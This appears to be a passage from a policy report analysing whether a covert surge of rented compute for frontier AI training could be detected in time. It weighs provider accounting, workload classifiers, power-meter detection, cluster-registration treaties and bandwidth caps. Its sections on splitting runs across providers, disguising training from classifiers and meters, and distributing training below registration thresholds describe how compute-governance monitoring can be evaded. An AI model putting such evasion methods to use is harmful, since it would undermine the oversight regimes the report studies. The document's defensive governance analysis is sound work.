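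The fastest renter would be a leading lab working with its own government, since the lab knows how to train the model and the government can supply the chips. If the US government ordered SpaceX to give all of Colossus 2 to a lab whose code and data were ready, the lab would need 33 days: a week of trials, 12 days of training and two weeks of post-training. Waiting for SpaceX to answer the order would add as much as three weeks.

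## What would reveal a surge

A lab working with its own government could finish so quickly that other governments would have to notice almost at once to stop it. A renter that depends on willing sellers needs months and must deal with many more people, any of whom might raise the alarm. The fifth premise, that nobody who could stop the run notices it in time, therefore depends on who sees each signal and how early.

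| Signal | Who sees it | When it appears | Who could act | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large order and prepayment | provider, lenders, banks | days or weeks before the handover | provider and its government | a lease for serving users |
| Chip-hours and network traffic | provider | within hours or days of the first trial run | provider | permitted training, scientific simulations |
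| Higher rents, no chips to rent | everyone in the market | days to weeks after the order | nobody directly | ordinary shortages |
| Cancelled capacity | displaced tenants | at the handover or earlier | tenants, by complaining or going to the press | late deliveries, broken hardware |
| Large new customer in company accounts | investors | up to four months after the contract | regulators, journalists | any large contract |
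| Changed power use | operator, or inspectors with a meter | first day of training | inspectors | other work with a regular cycle |
| Staff leaks | colleagues, journalists, spies | any time | governments | rumors, forged documents |
| Shipments | suppliers, customs officers | seldom in a surge | export-control offices | routine replacements |

The times are rough estimates for a lab that takes over one large running site. Shipments are the weakest signal because a surge doesn't involve moving any chips.

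### What a provider's own records show

The cloud provider sees the order first and can watch the customer's activity until the lease ends. Heim and colleagues want providers to use this position to help enforce AI rules, and describe two techniques for doing so.

Compute accounting estimates how much computation a customer has used or could use. In the simplest version, the provider needs only billing records and multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the rental and an assumed utilization. A more precise version uses measurements such as readings from counters on the chips, traffic between servers and power consumption. The simplest version is cruder, but customers can hardly falsify what they are billed for.

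In a surge, the provider can start accounting for compute before the chips do any work. A customer who books 200,000 H100s for 91 days could perform about 6e26 FLOP at 40% utilization, so the provider knows from the order alone that the reference run would fit, but not whether the customer will train one huge model, train fifty small ones or serve a chatbot.

Classifying workloads could help a provider detect a large pretraining run. Such a run uses tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, keeps them busy at a fairly constant level, produces regular patterns of traffic between servers and exchanges little data with the outside world. In interviews with six providers, Heim and colleagues learned that clouds often already collect such data to improve their services. The researchers suggest that a provider verify the customer's identity, ask what the chips are for, compare the answer with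 an automatic classification of the workload and investigate doubtful cases.

Heim and colleagues cite experiments in which classifiers distinguished AI jobs across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs vary more. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. At that rate, a provider with 1,000 large customers, one of them running a surge, would wrongly flag about 50.

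Accuracy also falls when the customer tries to mislead the provider. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that a test by Rahman and Tajdari identified training with 98.2% accuracy from chip readings taken once a second, but with only 43 to 87% accuracy for the hardest disguised jobs. A tenant is still easier to monitor than an owner because, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), it controls its own software but not the hardware or the system underneath. Training also involves a backward pass through the model, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and uses proportionally more energy.

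Even a perfect classifier would only show that a customer is training a model. To enforce a cap that allows smaller runs, the provider has to know which jobs belong to the same model, and it normally can't look at a customer's code or data. Some chips can keep a job confidential and still let the customer prove selected facts about it, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues considered this unproven in real data centers.

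A provider that suspects a surge must also report it for the surge to be revealed. The US proposal of January 2024 would have required providers to report a foreign customer's large training run within fifteen days, according to ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud*. Without such a duty, a provider that reports its customer may lose a billion dollars in rent and gain nothing.

### Orders split across providers

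A renter might divide its order so that no provider sees the whole run. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could detect it if five assumptions hold:

- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
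- They can record key measurements for every job.
- They can verify who their customers are.
- They may share reports on large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
- Developers want a finished model within about 18 months.

The method first compares each job with three thresholds, for total FLOP, FLOP per second and bandwidth between servers. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three, and as potential training if it exceeds any. If the law limits runs to 1e26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a total FLOP threshold of 1e24, to catch the parts of a split run. The method then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, including those that run in sequence and those that run in parallel and exchange a lot of data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

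Seferis and Fist set the speed threshold so low that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. For the reference run, the threshold is about 13,000 H100s. Clouds rent out perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents, so at most about 1,200 customers could be that large, and probably far fewer are, which means inspectors could look at all of them.

The method would also flag every large lab that only serves users, because total FLOP alone can make a job suspicious, so in effect it lists big customers. Seferis and Fist accept the false alarms, since few companies can afford frontier training and an unnecessary inspection does little harm compared with a missed run. Fist also co-wrote the paper that raised concerns about a 5% error rate. The two views are compatible if a flag leads to a few questions from the provider, but not if it leads to one government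 accusing another.

They support their claims with reasoning rather than tests. They argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training requires. Sites that train together also have to exchange data at regular intervals. They identify one case where detection would fail, which is a run split into parts that hardly need to communicate. Training a trillion-parameter model across ten sites of 20,000 H100s each would not be such a case, because each site would need about 40 gigabits per second. At the earlier estimate of 1.4 MB per second for 72 GPUs, a site of that size serving text would need only about 3 gigabits per second.

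The first assumption is the weakest. Fewer than ten providers may be able to host a whole frontier run, but many more can host a useful part of one, and a one-week sample of H100 advertisements in October 2026 included 34 providers. The method also adds up jobs by customer, which is a problem when it is unclear who the customer is. ByteDance's chips in Norway, for example, were in the name of a Singapore subsidiary.

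RAND's June 2025 game-theoretic study of cloud monitoring was less reassuring. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the study's model shows that a developer could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8e23 FLOP, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 1e22 FLOP each. This would evade a threshold that applies to each job separately. The method of Seferis and Fist would add the jobs up, if the providers shared their records and knew that the jobs had one owner. The reference run would use more than 800 times as much compute as BLOOM, so it would have to be split into 50,000 jobs of 1e22 FLOP. Job-by-job thresholds therefore weaken a very low cap more than a cap near the frontier.

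### Price as an alarm

A buyer who suddenly rents hundreds of thousands of chips might push up rents, but so might a shortage of newer chips. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100 rent on Ornn's index rose about 22% in the month to September 7, 2026, from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour. It attributes the rise to a shortage of Nvidia's newest chips, which drove customers back to the H100. Nobody has reported a covert run from that period.

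A 22% rise is also not very unusual for this market. Within the same 30 days, the rent on Ornn's index ranged from about $2.50 to more than $3. A separate measure of completed neocloud rentals stood at about $2.62 in mid-September, 20% below Ornn's figure from the week before, so an analyst could see or miss a jump of this size depending on the index chosen.

A surge should show up in availability before it shows up in price, since chips run out before posted rates rise. But on-demand capacity had already sold out in the spring of 2026, so a surge then could not have reduced it. If a glut left 10% of the rental fleet unsold, the 30-day order would take less than a third of the spare chips, which might look like a market recovery.

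The largest known transfer of running chips hardly involved the open market. SpaceX leased Anthropic a site that SpaceX's own AI business had been using, so the deal didn't reduce the supply available to other customers. The deal became public because Anthropic announced it and SpaceX described it in a prospectus, weeks before the full handover. If the two companies had kept quiet, rental prices probably wouldn't have changed noticeably. A price jump is a good reason to ask providers who has been buying, but neither a jump nor its absence is strong evidence about whether a surge is under way.

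### Tenants, accounts and leaks

Customers who lose their chips to a surge renter could reveal the surge. If a government ordered a provider to clear a whole site, the displaced tenants would know the date they lost their capacity, and the larger tenants' users would notice too. The press might report it within days. One cancelled cluster would attract little attention because cloud customers are used to late deliveries, but many cancellations by one provider in the same week would be harder to explain.

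Company accounts are a slower signal and may not name the customer, as with Anthropic's payments in SpaceX's third-quarter report. A lease signed at the start of a quarter may not appear in the accounts for three or four months, and a privately held provider may publish no accounts at all. Investors could still notice if one customer suddenly provided most of a neocloud's revenue, but most neoclouds already depend on a few large customers.

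Leaks have a better record of revealing chip deals. Bloomberg obtained details of Moonshot's contracts for 32 servers, or about 256 chips, and journalists reported ByteDance's Malaysian cluster while it was still a plan. The 30-day order is more than 800 times as large as Moonshot's deal in H100-equivalents. However, the press watches Chinese chip deals unusually closely, and nobody can count the deals that never leaked. Companies can also dispute leaks, as Moonshot did.

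### Measuring a site's power

AI supercomputers draw dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives this as one reason governments can find them. In a surge, the data center's location is already known, so outsiders need to find out whether its use has changed.

Kimpson and colleagues propose detecting training with a power meter on the site's supply cable. When many chips train in step, they all compute at once, then draw less power while they exchange results, so the site's consumption rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. The training rhythm drifts as chips slow down or warm up, so the method uses an algorithm from sonar that can track a faint tone as its frequency changes. The meter has to take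 at least two readings a second. The operator only has to allow the meter, and inspectors don't have to trust the operator's hardware.

In simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would still produce about three false alarms a day at every site. With a full day of readings, the method caught at least 87% of runs using the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%. If inspectors monitored 1,000 sites and tested each once a day, they would have to look into about one false alarm a day in total.

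In small training experiments, the best disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267%. If the same increase applied to the lab with 200,000 H100s, its 91-day main run would take 176 to 334 days, which would give every other signal more time to appear.

These results come from simulated data, and the simulated site devoted 90% of its AI power to one job. The meter detects the rhythm of training, so other work with a similar cycle can also trigger it. It is most useful at a site that has declared that it only serves users, because a site where training is allowed would show the rhythm every day. Reinforcement learning is another gap because it uses so much inference, which takes 64% of the chip-hours in the earlier example of a run split evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

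### A treaty that registers clusters

Most of these signals currently depend on someone choosing to look for them. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require states to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the links in AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center.

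Inspectors would already know where a registered site is, how many chips it has and what those chips are supposed to be doing, and they could install meters long before anyone broke the cap. The treaty would not stop a provider from changing tenants overnight, but inspectors would be observing the new tenant from the start.

A run spread over thousands of small, unregistered groups of chips is harder to find. The draft treaty forbids such runs, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that the ban could be hard to enforce, because the owner of any one group could deny that it was part of something larger. After simulating such runs, MIRI proposed a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In its simulation, this limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier run and requires five times as many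 sites. MIRI expects such a network to have tens of thousands of sites, each needing visits from technicians, any of whom might report it. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and let the United States and China carry out surprise inspections.

Covenant-72B would not have escaped registration even under the original rule, because each participant's eight B200s count as about 18 H100-equivalents.

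The doubled cost is a guess about something nobody has tried, because the simulator extrapolates from experiments much smaller than a frontier run. MIRI's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) itself warns that developers could arrange their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring. The plan also depends on inspectors locating nearly all existing chips when the treaty takes effect. If they missed 1% of the 32 million H100-equivalents now in use, the missing 320,000 would outnumber the 244,000 in the 60-day order, although they would probably be scattered.

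Registration would also burden universities and small companies, since even two servers can reach the limit. The two inspecting powers would be the same states that could most easily order their own clouds to carry out a surge, so the treaty would work only if each allowed the other to inspect its data centers.

### Limits on the links between chips

A treaty could also slow the links between registered servers, so that they could serve users but not train a large model together. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this idea on two servers with four GPUs in total. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes. DiLoCo, the low-communication method, cut a training run's total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still large enough to trigger an alarm set at 1 MB per second.

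A hard limit at that level would block the run as well as raise an alarm. A renter would first have to persuade or force the operator to remove it, and inspectors might see that happen before training began.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list many problems with their own monitor. It was software whose readings a dishonest operator could easily falsify. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the limit, which would cause false alarms at honest sites unless the rules made an exception. Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes per second with only one request every two seconds, so a busier server might well exceed the limit. Reinforcement learning might stay below the limit much of the time.

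Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a looser cap of 1 gigabit per second for each group of 72 GPUs. That is about 1.7 MB per second per GPU, compared with 0.5 in the four-GPU test. Users' requests would go to randomly chosen groups, which makes it hard for the groups to cooperate. In an appendix written by an AI model, the company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as much chip time. Nobody has built the system yet. Lucid Computing also concedes that the design gives weaker protection against models smaller than the current frontier, which a surge renter might want if it only aimed to match an older model.

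The groups could only run inference, which would disrupt fine-tuning, debugging and much research. Such limits might suit a large site that only runs a chatbot, but they would be much harder to impose on a cloud that rents the same servers to hundreds of customers, some of whom have good reasons to train small models.

### A surge inside one company's fleet

A lab that trains on chips it already controls places no order and displaces no other tenant, so the run would not show up in rents, contracts or company accounts. This is a realistic case for the largest labs, since OpenAI's research chips alone were enough for the 30-day order at the end of 2025.

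Users might notice if the lab tightened its usage limits to free more chips. But labs also tighten limits when demand exceeds supply, and a lab that used only its research chips wouldn't need to limit usage.

If the lab leases its chips, the provider can still see chip-hours and network traffic. But large labs train models all the time, so detecting training gives the provider no new information. To find a breach of the cap, someone would have to follow each model through all its jobs and add up the computation. If the lab owns its data centers, it also controls the records. Heim and colleagues saw this problem and wanted the same duties to apply to companies that supply their own computing. Those duties would need outside inspectors, because a company that intends to break the cap is unlikely to report itself.

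The most promising sources of evidence are the people involved and any meters or inspectors already on the site. A lab's researchers would probably know that a very large run was under way, though they might not know that it was forbidden if the lab described it as several smaller runs.

### Whether the alarm would come in time

An alarm is useful only if it leaves other governments time to respond, which we assumed earlier takes four weeks. The table compares the last day an alarm would be useful with the day a report would be filed under the 2024 US proposal, fifteen days after the main run starts. Days are counted from the decision.

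| Renter | Main run | Model finished | Latest useful alarm | Fifteen-day report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, ten sites | from day 112 to between days 220 and 282 | days 248 to 310 | days 220 to 282 | day 127 |
| Lab starting from nothing, 200,000 H100s | days 54 to 145 | day 159 | day 131 | day 69 |
| Lab with lease, code and data ready, 522,000 H100s | days 7 to 42 | day 56 | day 28 | day 22 |
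| Prepared lab with government help, all of Colossus 2 | days 7 to 19 | day 33 | day 5 | day 22 |

For the first two renters, nearly every signal would have time to appear before the model was finished. Providers would know about the order months earlier, and even company accounts might show the new customer in time. Such a surge could stay secret only if everyone involved kept quiet or nobody had a duty to ask.

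The prepared lab leaves much less time for detection. Its lease would look like any other lease for serving users, so the first clear sign would be a change in how the chips were used. A provider or a meter could detect that change during the week of trials. A fifteen-day report would arrive with six days to spare, but company accounts would come too late.

If a government helped with the surge, only signals from the first five days would come in time. The provider would be under government orders and might have to stay silent, so other states would have to rely on meters they control, displaced tenants and leaks. If SpaceX took three weeks to respond to the government's order, those states would have three more weeks.

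How soon an inspector could prove a breach depends on the cap. The lab with 200,000 H100s would pass a cap of 1e24 FLOP about four hours into the main run, but could train legally for 18 days under a cap of 1e26 FLOP. Under the higher cap, an inspector who raised the alarm in the first week would have evidence only of a very large permitted run, and would have to argue from the size of the rental order that a violation was coming.

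An alarm four weeks before the model is finished may also come too late, because once the main run ends, the renter has a base model that it can quickly copy to another site and refine there. If governments have to act before the main run ends, the latest useful alarm for the prepared lab moves from day 28 to day 14, and the fifteen-day report arrives eight days late. The lab with government help would complete its main run in 19 days, so a four-week response could not stop the run even if the alarm came on the first day.
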